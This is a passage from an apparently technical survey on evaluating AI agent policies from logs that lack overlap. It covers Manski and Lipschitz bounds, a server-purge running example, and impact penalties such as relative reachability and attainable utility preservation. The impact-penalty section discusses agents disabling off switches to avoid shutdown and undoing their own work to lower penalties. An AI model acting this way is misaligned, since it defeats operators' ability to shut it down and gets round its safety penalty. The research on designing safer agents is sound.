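Statistical models of the logging policy can do this without any such decision by the analyst. Zivich and colleagues pointed out that logistic regression, a common way to estimate these probabilities, never returns exactly zero. They also considered a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees. With at least ten records in each final branch of a tree, its estimates were close to those of the logistic model, but with a minimum of five, the calculation could end in a division by zero. Whether the analyst sees an error can therefore depend on a model setting, such as this minimum, that is unrelated to the servers or patients being studied.

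The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because it can correct the outcome model only where there are recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions. If the model predicted a loss of 0.50 for production purges, the estimate would be 0.23, and the records would contain nothing to move it toward 0.39. Khan and colleagues call the assumption that a model can extrapolate in this way "strong and unverifiable".

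### What a causal graph can and cannot supply

An engineer who understands the system may hope to do better by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the server example, arrows run from the type of server to the action, from the type to the loss, and from the action to the loss. The *do-calculus*, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of rules for rewriting a question about an intervention in terms of quantities that can be observed. For this graph, it leads to the adjustment formula

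$$P(\text{loss} \mid do(\text{purge})) = \sum_{\text{type}} P(\text{loss} \mid \text{purge}, \text{type})\,P(\text{type})$$

One of the terms, the probability of a loss given a purge of a production server, is undefined because the log records no such purge. The graph shows the engineer which numbers to look up, but the log doesn't contain them.

*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the graph is fully known but the answer is still undetermined. The example amounts to two switches and two outcomes. Each switch may affect its own outcome, and a hidden factor affects both outcomes. In the records, the switches are always in the same position. The outcomes agree with probability 5/9 when both switches are off and 4/9 when both are on.

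As long as the switches move together, nobody can tell which one matters, so the records don't determine what happens if someone turns on only the second switch. In one model that fits the graph and the records, only the second switch has any effect, and the outcomes agree with probability 4/9. In another, only the first switch has an effect, and the probability is 5/9. (The paper gives these figures as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0, but those are half as large.) Applying the do-calculus mechanically gives the result that the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the records determine it, but the resulting formula conditions on a combination of switch positions that never occurs.

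Specialists have overlooked the positivity requirement too. Kivva and colleagues showed that a general identification algorithm published in 2019 gives wrong results without positivity, and that the proof of its completeness depended on models that violate it. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023) found in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* that two later papers also relied on such models.

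The error can be harder to see with continuous quantities, because analysts routinely fit smooth curves through them. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to medicine. Suppose doctors always set the dose equal to a severity score that averages zero, and the outcome is dose plus severity plus noise. In the records, the outcome is on average twice the dose. If a doctor gave everyone a dose of 3, the average outcome would be 3, since severity averages zero. The formulas "twice the dose" and "dose plus severity" fit the records equally well, but after adjusting for severity, the first gives 6 and the second gives the correct answer of 3.

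For the adjustment formula, it is enough that each action has a positive probability in each kind of situation, as Chen and Darwiche (2024) note in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*. Many identification results make the stronger assumption that every combination of all the observed variables has a positive probability. Chen and Darwiche also proved that if an action can influence the outcome, its effect is in general not identifiable unless the action has a positive overall probability. The server log meets this minimum, since 0.6% of all decisions are purges, but it does not meet the condition for adjustment.

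*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that some unidentifiable effects become identifiable with extra knowledge, for example that a variable has no influence in a particular context. If an engineer knew that the type of server made no difference to the harm from a purge, the 60 test purges would be enough, but in the example it makes a large difference.

### More detail makes overlap harder

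Recording more about each server can replace a confounding problem with an overlap problem. If the company added a column showing which test servers hold unfinished experiments, the common cause would no longer be hidden, but the analyst would see that none of the 60 purges took place on such a server. This is progress because the analyst would know what data is missing, but the records still wouldn't show what happens when a server with unfinished experiments is purged.

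*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies this tension in general. Recording more covariates, the details of each case, makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing, but also makes the decision-maker's action easier to predict. If the covariates predict the action perfectly for some group of cases, that group has no overlap.

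*Strict overlap* requires each of two actions to have at least some minimum probability $\eta$ in every kind of situation. The performance guarantees of many modern estimators depend on it. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the action with accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a program can correctly predict the operators' action from the records 99% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 1%, and some records may need weights of 100 or more.

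Strict overlap also limits how much the cases that received one action can differ from those that received the other. Suppose each action is taken half the time overall and has at least a 10% chance in every case, and the covariates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. By a bound that D'Amour and colleagues derived, the average difference between the two groups' covariate means is then at most $2.67/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of covariates. With 100 covariates, that is 0.27 standard deviations. With 10,000, it is 0.027, so the two groups must have almost the same mean on the average covariate. Careful operators do not choose which servers to purge in a way that produces such similar groups.

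The restriction loosens if the covariates are highly correlated, or if the decision depends on only a few of them and those few include every common cause of the action and the outcome. If an analyst tries to restore overlap by dropping the column about experiments, the original problem returns.

### Sequences nobody has tried

Operators may often switch off a server's backups for maintenance and often delete old files, but never do one right after the other on the same server. The log then contains both actions but not the dangerous sequence. *Offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying any actions itself, has to deal with many such missing sequences.

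Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data this takes if the designer can choose the best possible logging policy, but has to fix it before collection starts. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed is at least of the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\varepsilon$ how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. With three actions, 20 nights and more than 20 states, the numerator is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. With only five states it is 81.

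A combination lock shows where the exponent comes from. If a lock opens only after 20 correct turns in a row, with three options for each, random attempts succeed about once in 3.5 billion. Someone who can see after each turn whether it was right, and can start again, needs at most three tries per turn. But that is experimenting, and an agent that must not experiment has only the random attempts. Xiao and colleagues also proved that the problem remains even if the starting policy is nearly optimal. They criticised benchmarks for giving the opposite impression, since promising results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy.

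A model may be able to predict the effect of a combination missing from the log by adding up the effects of its recorded features. For example, it could use data on production servers and data on purges to predict the effect of purging a production server. For single decisions, this works if the outcome is a weighted sum of the features and the log covers them well. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that it can fail badly for sequences of decisions. Even if the action values of every policy are exact weighted sums of $d$ known features, and the data cover those features as evenly as possible, evaluating a policy over $H$ steps can require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records, or about 95 trillion for ten features and 20 steps. This is because errors spread from one step's estimate to another's, as in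 fitted Q-evaluation, and can multiply along the way.

These are worst cases, and many actual systems are far easier. Server maintenance may well have few relevant states or short sequences. Wang and colleagues also identified ways to avoid them, such as having a log that closely resembles the target policy's behaviour, or features that satisfy much stronger conditions. But the company has no such log for a policy that purges production servers.

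### Answering a different question

When overlap fails, the standard advice is often to change the policy or the question. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb based on a score for how poorly the log covers the target policy. If the score is above about 100, the paper recommends not deploying the policy until there are more data or the policy is closer to the logged behaviour. If importance weights serve as the score, purges of test servers are right at the limit and purges of production servers have an infinite score.

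*Trimming* drops the cases in which overlap fails. In the server example, it leaves only the test servers, for which the estimate of 0.05 is correct. But the person making the decision may not be told that the estimate applies only to test servers. Trimming can also discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the share of cases an analyst can keep is at most the error rate of the best classifier divided by the minimum probability required for each action. If a classifier predicts the operators' choices with 99.5% accuracy, and the analyst requires each action to have at least a 10% chance, at most 5% of the cases remain. These tend to be cases in which the operators' choice was hard to predict, so they are probably not the ones with the most at stake.

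An analyst can also keep all the cases and remove the unsupported actions from the target policy. A policy that purges half of the time and waits otherwise would then always wait on production servers. A policy that always purges would have no action left there, so someone would have to choose another. Sachdeva and colleagues noted that an agent restricted in this way can never take an unsupported action, even if it is the best one and the log has many examples of similar actions in similar situations. A company that wants to avoid side effects may want this restriction, but it rules out purging without estimating what purging would do.

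*Incremental interventions*, which the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed in 2019, change the question more subtly. Instead of asking what would happen if everyone took the action, the analyst asks what would happen if its odds were multiplied by some factor $\delta$. A logging probability $\pi_0$ becomes

$$\pi_\delta = \frac{\delta \pi_0}{\delta \pi_0 + 1 - \pi_0}$$

| Factor $\delta$ | Purge rate on test servers | Purge rate on production servers |
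|---|---|---|
| 1 (as logged) | 1.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 0% |

Zivich and colleagues list this method among the alternatives that avoid the structural positivity assumption, and the last column shows how. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the method never estimates the effect of production purges. It can help a manager decide whether operators should purge somewhat more often where they already do, but it can't predict what happens when an agent does something no operator would do.

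*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) instead keeps the original question. It splits the answer into a part that the data determine and a part that they don't, and accepts a range of values for the second part.

### Caution and missing data

The more carefully people avoid an action, the less data their logs contain about its effects. Sachdeva and colleagues observed that full support is especially unrealistic when many actions have poor rewards, because a working system has no reason to take them. Khan and colleagues added that trying every action with some probability can be ethically or financially prohibitive when the stakes are high. Xiao and colleagues considered fields such as health care and hazard management, where the people responsible must approve a logging policy before it is used and are unlikely to approve one that sometimes does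 something disastrous.

A few records of a feared action can be worse than none. Suppose the operators had purged four production servers, each time after checking that the customer had closed the account and no longer needed the files. None of the purges caused any loss. Overlap now formally holds, with a purge rate of 0.1% and weights of 1,000, and importance weighting gives an estimated loss of zero for production purges. Without those four records, the cell for production purges would have been empty, and someone might have noticed. Other records of drastic actions come from accidents, like the deletion at PocketOS. These are informative because nobody had checked that the action was safe, but they are few, and each depends on the details of one system.

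Automation can make the gap permanent. If the maintenance agent sensibly leaves production servers alone, its decisions go into the log that the company uses to train the next agent. After a few years, the log may contain millions of decisions but no production purge. By then, the original operators who could have explained why they never ran one may have left.

A person who saw 4,000 production decisions without a purge, alongside 60 purges on test servers, would probably suspect that the operators considered purging in production dangerous. The estimators in the table don't include that inference, because they use the operators' choices only to calculate weights, or not at all. The inference is uncertain, since the operators may simply have lacked permission, but it at least points in the right direction, unlike the estimate of 0.05.

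## Bounds on the effect of an action never taken

An analyst can't determine the loss from a production purge using the log, but does know that purges of test servers have an average loss of 0.05 and that any purge loses between none and all of the files that someone needs. With *partial identification*, the analyst reports every value consistent with the data and some stated assumptions, instead of a single number.

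Khan and colleagues begin by splitting the value of the target policy into a part that the data settle and a part that they don't:

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)>0}\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)\Big]}_{V_1}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)=0}\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)\Big]}_{V_2}$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the true average outcome of action $a$ in situation $s$. $V_1$ covers the actions that operators sometimes took in that kind of situation, and any standard estimator can estimate it. $V_2$ covers the actions they never took. For "always purge" on all servers, $V_1$ is the 0.03 from the test servers, and $V_2$ is 0.4 times the unknown loss from a production purge.

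### Using only the range of the outcome

The simplest way to bound $V_2$ is to put in the lowest and the highest possible outcome. If outcomes lie between $\ell$ and $h$, and the target policy takes unsupported actions in a share $u$ of all decisions, then

$$V_1 + u\ell \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; V_1 + uh$$

These are *Manski bounds*, named after the economist Charles Manski, who published bounds of this kind in 1990. For the servers, they run from 0.03 to 0.43. The lower bound is the correct answer in the harmless world and the upper bound is the correct answer in the disaster world, so no method can narrow the range without a further assumption. The range contains the true loss of 0.39, while none of the usual estimators gave a value near it.

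More records of the same kind would only make $V_1$ more precise. Sixty purges leave some doubt about it, and if the analyst uses the 95% limit of 0.21 from Hoeffding's inequality for the test servers, the upper end rises from 0.43 to about 0.53. More data would shrink that extra 0.10 but not the gap of 0.40.

The gap is $u(h-\ell)$ wide, so Manski bounds are informative when a policy rarely does anything unsupported. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, applied this approach to a study of 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within 24 hours of admission. Some patients were almost certain to receive the catheter and others almost certain not to. A standard doubly robust analysis gave a confidence interval that covered every possible effect on 30-day survival, from −1 to 1, because a few patients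 had enormous weights. Susmann and colleagues instead assumed the worst and the best outcomes for patients with extreme probabilities and used the usual estimate for everyone else. Their interval was −0.10 to −0.03. If the 72 recorded covariates include every common cause of treatment and survival, this means the catheter lowered survival by 3 to 10 percentage points.

The method worked because very few patients had extreme probabilities. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst choose how small a probability must be to count as extreme, and they correct the confidence interval to account for trying many cut-offs. In the server example, any cut-off of 1% or more would also discard the 60 test-server purges, and the bounds would run from 0 to 1.

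Narrow bounds can also mislead. Suppose the agent copies the operators, except that it purges a production server once in a thousand production decisions. Then $u$ is 0.0004, and the analyst knows the average loss almost exactly, but each purge could still destroy a customer's only archive. The bounds also need a known maximum. The share of lost files cannot exceed 1, but if the company measured loss in money, including lawsuits and departing customers, someone would have to guess the largest possible loss, and the upper bound would depend on that guess.

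### Assuming that similar servers respond alike

Manski bounds make no use of any similarity between test and production servers. To use it, the analyst can add a *Lipschitz* assumption, which limits how fast the average outcome can change from one situation to another:

$$|q(s,a) - q(s',a)| \le L\, d(s,s')$$

The distance $d$ measures how different two situations are, and the constant $L$ is the largest change in the average outcome per unit of distance. A small $L$ is a strong assumption.

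Suppose the company uses features such as the age of the files, the number of users and the type of server to calculate distances, and every production server is 0.3 from the nearest logged purge, where the average loss is 0.05. The loss from a production purge must then be within $0.3L$ of 0.05 and between 0 and 1.

| $L$ | Loss from a production purge | Loss from "always purge" | Contains the true 0.39? |
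|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.11 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.29 | No |
| about 2.83 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.39 | Only just |
| 3.17 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.43 | Yes |

At $L = 0.5$ the range is a fifth as wide as the Manski range, but it excludes the true value. When $L$ is large enough for the range to include the true value, the assumption barely narrows the Manski range.

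A real log has many servers at many distances from each other. Khan and colleagues therefore state the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For a single action $a$, let $t_i$ stand for the unknown average outcome in situation $s_i$. The lower limit on $V_2$ is the solution of

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\pi_0(a\mid s_i)=0}\pi(a\mid s_i)\,t_i$$

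subject to two conditions. Any two values $t_i$ and $t_j$ may differ by at most $L\,d(s_i,s_j)$, and wherever the log supports the action, $t_i$ must equal the prediction $\hat q(s_i,a)$ of a fitted outcome model. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper limit.

With 10,000 records there are about 50 million pairs to constrain, but the program has a simple solution. For each unsupported case, the lower limit is

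$$t_i = \max_{j:\,\pi_0(a\mid s_j)>0}\bigl[\hat q(s_j,a) - L\,d(s_i,s_j)\bigr]$$

or the lowest possible outcome, if that is higher. The analyst only has to compare each production server with the supported cases, and can ignore comparisons between production servers. To see why, suppose production server A is 0.3 away from a logged purge and production server B is 0.1 away from A. By the triangle inequality, B is at most 0.4 away from the logged purge, so comparing B with the purge directly always gives a limit at least as tight as going through A. This cuts the worst-case computing time from the order of $n^5$ to the order of $n^2$.

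Khan and colleagues also proved that the estimated limits converge to the tightest limits the assumption allows, provided that $L$ is large enough and the outcome model becomes accurate wherever the log has data. Convergence can be slow, because with $p$ covariates the mean squared error of a limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-2/(p+2)}$, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With eight covariates, halving this error takes about 32 times as many records, whereas for Manski bounds it takes twice as many. More records make the estimates of the two limits more precise, but the distance between the limits remains.

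### Tests where the answer was known

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two semi-synthetic problems, which they made by removing some of the actions from real data. The first used Yeast, a standard classification dataset with 1,299 usable examples and eight covariates. Each action was a guess at which of four classes an example belonged to, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was correct. The logging policy never made a guess that the target policy had less than a 5% chance of making.

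With samples of 10,000, the intervals included the true value or missed it by less than 0.01 in 96.9% of cases at $L = 3$ and 98.4% at $L = 5$, compared with 99.2% for Manski bounds. The figure fell to 9.5% at $L = 2$ and zero at $L = 1$. These failures were easy to notice because the fitted model usually changed faster than $L$ allowed even where there were data, so the linear program had no solution. With the server log, the same check would not show that $L$ was too small. If every logged purge causes a loss of about 0.05, a model of those purges is nearly flat and satisfies even a very small $L$.

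The second problem used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page during one hour in May 2009, when Yahoo was choosing the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy, under which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only promising articles. They then evaluated policies that showed random articles to more of these users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the visits lacked overlap. A fitted model on its own overestimated the click rate. At $L = 1$ the intervals were 91.5% narrower than Manski bounds when 4.3% of visits lacked overlap and 73.5% narrower when 16.8% did. For larger values of $L$ the intervals consistently intersected the confidence interval from the randomised data.

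This is encouraging for problems like Yahoo's, where people with similar covariates probably click at similar rates. But it is weak evidence about deletions, because seeing a dull article has no irreversible effect on a reader.

### Choosing L and the distance

Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what the policy has to achieve and then finding how large $L$ could be before the guarantee fails, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. In the Yahoo data, one of the policies was guaranteed to have a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as $L$ was no more than 0.5.

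Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, developed the same idea for confidence intervals. They use ordinary statistics where overlap is good and consider the worst possible smooth function only where it is poor. They raise $L$ until the main finding no longer holds, then judge whether that $L$ is plausible from how fast outcomes change where overlap is good. Their intervals also account for the limited number of records, while the bounds of Khan and colleagues depend on how well the outcome model fits.

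Suppose the company will accept an average loss of up to 0.10 from "always purge". The upper limit is $0.03 + 0.4\,(0.05 + 0.3L)$, which stays below 0.10 as long as $L$ is below about 0.42. The analyst finds that the loss on the test servers never changes by more than 0.2 per unit of distance, and concludes that the margin is comfortable. The company then purges its production servers and loses 90% of the files that people need from them.

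The check fails because it measures smoothness only among test servers. Khan and colleagues point out that the steepest slope in the supported data gives only a lower limit on $L$, because the outcome may change much faster elsewhere. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* uses a similar slope as a reference point and says that whether a given $L$ is large enough is "generally unverifiable". In its simulations, 95% intervals contained the truth 97% of the time when $L$ was half the correct value and 93% when it was a quarter. In the server example, however, half of the required $L$ gives an upper limit of 0.22, far below 0.39.

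The distance measure matters as much as $L$, because only their product enters the bounds. The true loss from a production purge exceeds that from the nearest logged purge by 0.85, so $L\,d$ has to be at least 0.85. If the company gave the type of server twice as much weight and the distance became 0.6, an $L$ of 1.42 would be enough. Khan and colleagues warn that with very many covariates, most cases are far from each other and the bounds become loose. They also warn that with categorical data, neighbouring cases may have quite different outcomes. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies* compares cases only within the same category. If "production" were such a category, there would be no logged purge to compare with, and the range would go back to 0.03 to 0.43, which is probably the right answer for a company that knows nothing else about its production servers.

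The same paper applies this analysis to 259 women in California's Salinas Valley, to estimate how their risk of high blood pressure would change if their exposure to one class of pesticide, neonicotinoids, were lower and their exposure to six others stayed the same. Farms tend to use several of these pesticides together, so few women had such a combination. At a 5% reduction, a quarter of the hypothetical exposures lay outside the region with adequate data, and at 20% nearly half did. A standard analysis found a statistically significant benefit for all reductions of 8% or more, but with $L$ set to 0.15, the bounds no longer excluded a zero effect once the reduction reached 12%.

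### Only copies and other thresholds

Lipschitz bounds suit effects that build up gradually, such as those of a slightly higher dose. The effects of high-impact actions often change abruptly at a threshold. Deleting an archive loses no data if a second copy exists, but may lose everything in it otherwise. Two servers can have the same users, software and file ages, and differ only in whether last night's backup finished. Even if the distance between them is 0.01, the loss from the same deletion can be 0 on one and 1 on the other, which would require an $L$ of at least 100. Railway's two ways of deleting a volume were just as close to each other, but only one could be undone.

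A column for the number of copies would reveal the gap in the log, as would a column for unfinished experiments. But the company has to think of such a column beforehand, and it can't estimate the threshold from the records of harmless purges.

However, in one simulation where two treatments reinforced each other and the slope had no upper limit, the intervals in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies* still contained the truth at least as often as intended. The paper suggests that the slopes may have stayed moderate in the region that mattered. That is plausible for a slope that grows gradually, but it gives no assurance about a sudden jump.

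### Knowing only the direction

Sometimes people know which of two cases is worse but not by how much. Khan and colleagues show that this knowledge, called a *monotonicity* assumption, can be included in the same kind of linear program. In their example, patients with higher medical risk scores should have worse outcomes on average.

An engineer might be confident that purging a production server does at least as much harm as purging a test server. The range for the loss from "always purge" then becomes 0.05 to 0.43. This rules out the harmless world and makes 0.05, the estimate most of the usual methods gave, the best case. The upper end stays at 0.43 because the log has no examples of anything worse than a production purge. The engineer could also assume that deleting files does at least as much harm as compressing them, and use the 360 logged compressions on production servers to set another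 lower limit.

Assuming the wrong direction can produce a range that excludes the true value. If the engineer assumed that production servers have better backups and so suffer less from a purge, the range would be 0.03 to 0.05. Combining the correct direction with $L = 2$ gives 0.05 to 0.29, which still excludes the true value. In general, the linear program also no longer has a simple solution when the two assumptions are combined, because unsupported cases can then restrict each other, so the analyst has to solve it numerically.

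Other assumptions give a single number instead of bounds. Tamano proposed weighting by the probability of an action given an *earlier* situation. If some of today's production servers were test servers last month, then servers with last month's label "test" do have logged purges. The estimate is correct if, among servers with the same earlier label and the same action, the outcome model's error does not depend on what the server is now. This condition fails in the example, because a model that predicts 0.05 is right for a server that is still a test server but off by 0.85 for one that has moved to production. The error can't be detected from the log because nobody purged a server after it moved.

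### Changing a rule that has no exceptions

A fixed rule produces a log with no overlap. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. The system adds up points for risk factors and flags anyone with 4 or more as being at elevated risk of a new violent crime. It never flags anyone with 3 points, so the data from 1,891 cases contain no direct evidence about a stricter or more lenient rule.

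Ben-Michael and colleagues consider every outcome model that agrees with the data and satisfies an assumption such as a Lipschitz limit. For each candidate rule, they calculate the lowest value under any of these models, and they choose the rule with the best worst case. The existing rule has no unknown part, so its worst case is its actual value. They replace it only if a new rule's worst case is better than that value. If the assumption is true, the chosen rule is therefore never worse than the existing one, apart from sampling error.

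The safe rule gives up some possible improvement. In an invented example with the correct Lipschitz limits, it raised the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule. In the Dane County data, the method supported flagging fewer people if the assumed harm of a new violent crime was low enough, and keeping the existing rule if it was high. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the cash bail recommendation.

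For the maintenance agent, the existing rule is to leave production archives alone. Suppose waiting has an average loss of 0.25 on production servers, because full disks stop customers from saving new files. With $L = 2$, the worst case for a purge is 0.65, so the agent keeps waiting. With $L = 0.5$, the worst case is 0.20, so the agent purges and the actual loss is 0.90. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of $L$. The bounds can also be wider than needed to evaluate a single policy. Khan and colleagues found that, on a simplified version of the Yeast data, intervals constructed this way were 43% to 58% wider than their own.

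### When the log also hides the operators' reasons

All these bounds assume no hidden common cause. If a fifth of the test servers hold unfinished experiments that operators never purge, the true average loss from purging every test server is 0.20 instead of 0.05, and even $V_1$ is wrong.

Without any assumption about the operators' reasons, the analyst knows the outcome of a purge only for the 1% of test-server decisions in which one took place. The average loss from purging every time could be anything from 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to 0.0005 + 0.99 = 0.9905. Such bounds on the difference between two actions' average losses always include zero, so they can't show which action is better. The analyst sees the outcome of only one action in each case, so for losses between 0 and 1 the bounds are always 1 apart. Susmann and colleagues contrast this with missing overlap alone, where the bounds can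 exclude zero if the unsupported group is small compared with the effect.

*Sensitivity bounds* lie between these extremes. The analyst assumes a limit on the hidden difference and reports how the range grows as the limit rises. If purging the servers that operators left alone would cause at most 0.10 more loss than the logged purges did, the average loss on test servers is at most 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.10, or about 0.15. The limit would have to be slightly above 0.15 for the range to include the true average loss of 0.20.

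Another common model limits how much a hidden factor can change the odds of an action, for example to at most a factor of two. It cannot describe these operators, because their odds of purging a server with an experiment on it are zero, and no finite factor turns positive odds into zero. The model allows for operators who are somewhat more careful with valuable servers, but careful people often rule out a drastic action entirely.

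### Bounds over many decisions

If the agent acts night after night, the bounds widen quickly. After one unsupported action, the analyst no longer knows what state the server is in, so later actions have unknown effects even if the log contains many similar ones. Suppose the agent has an independent 1% chance each night of taking an unsupported action, and at the end the company gives the whole period a single score between 0 and 1. After $T$ nights, the share of histories with at least one unsupported action is $1 - 0.99^T$. The width of the Manski bounds equals this share, which is 0.18 after 20 nights, 0.63 after 100 and 0.95 after 300.

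Smoothness helps less for sequences of decisions than for single ones, because it has to hold for state changes as well as losses. If the distance between two servers starts at 0.3 and can grow by 20% each night, it may exceed 11 after 20 nights, and at that distance even an $L$ of 0.1 allows any loss between 0 and 1. The bounds can stay narrow if differences shrink over time, for example because a nightly job restores every server to a standard state. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies* leaves sequences of decisions to future work and suggests repeating its method at every step, with a separate Lipschitz limit for each. For 20 nights, the analyst would have to justify 20 values of $L$ without any records of the missing action.

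## What impact penalties must predict, and how missing data distorts them

In the server example, the analyst needed only the average loss for each action. An impact penalty also has to cover harms the designer did not think to list. Most proposals therefore measure something more general, namely what the agent could still reach or achieve after acting, compared with a baseline. To calculate this, the agent has to predict many possible futures, nearly all of which will never happen.

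### Three ways to measure lost options

A simple penalty for irreversible changes checks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same, at its maximum, for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires some irreversible change, the penalty then gives the agent no reason to avoid further ones.

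Their alternative looks at all the states the agent could get to. The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average reduction over all states $s$ in the set of states $S$, compared with the baseline $b_t$:

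$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t,b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\bigr)$$

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of $N$ auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. In its averaged form, the penalty is

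$$d_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

The auxiliary goals don't have to include anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues chose them at random, on the theory that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, broken factory equipment makes almost any product harder to make.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalises increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because operators may want to switch the agent off. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, avoiding the shutdown increases the agent's ability to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this.

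Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, began with the observation that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. They gave the agent a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task. To stop the agent from protecting things that would have disappeared anyway, the bonus also depends on how fast it could have completed the task from the baseline state:

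$$V_i(s_t,b_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\,N_i(b_t))}\right]$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of steps needed to reach the goal of task $i$. In a deterministic environment, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Newer methods still build on AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running.

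### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline is the *starting state*, because the agent can record it. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If customers delete their own files, the current state moves away from the starting state, and a maintenance agent could reduce its penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. Files that customers delete themselves are missing from this baseline too. However, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A maintenance agent could similarly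 free up disk space and then fill the disk again.

Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The penalty applies to each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. For example, Railway's dashboard delays deletions by 48 hours. Right after a deletion is requested, an agent trying to restore a file could still cancel the deletion, so the value of that goal would hardly change.

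To catch delayed effects, the agent can use a *rollout*, a simulated continuation under some fixed policy. It simulates both acting and doing nothing at the current step, continues each simulation with several steps of inaction, and then compares the results. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which an agent has two steps to disable its off switch. With their discount factor of 0.996 and "staying on" as the only auxiliary goal, disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 250 and waiting has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. Without a rollout, the penalty is only 1. If the rollout continues until the shutdown, the difference is close to 250. Their rollouts lasted nine steps. If each step is a night, that would cover a 48-hour delay but not a 30-day one.

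Rollouts need a policy to choose the agent's later actions, and doing nothing can be a strange choice. Lindner and colleagues observed that an agent considering a jump would have to assume it could do nothing to control its landing. They suggested using the agent's current policy instead, though this makes the penalty depend on even more actions.

The stepwise baseline has another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline from the start of the episode. To keep the agent from undoing effects it should preserve,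 they suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues objected that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

### What the agent has to know

These designs need different predictions, and the server log supports some much better than others.

| Prediction | Where it is needed | Evidence in the log for a production purge |
|---|---|---|
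| The state right after the action | Every measure and baseline | None |
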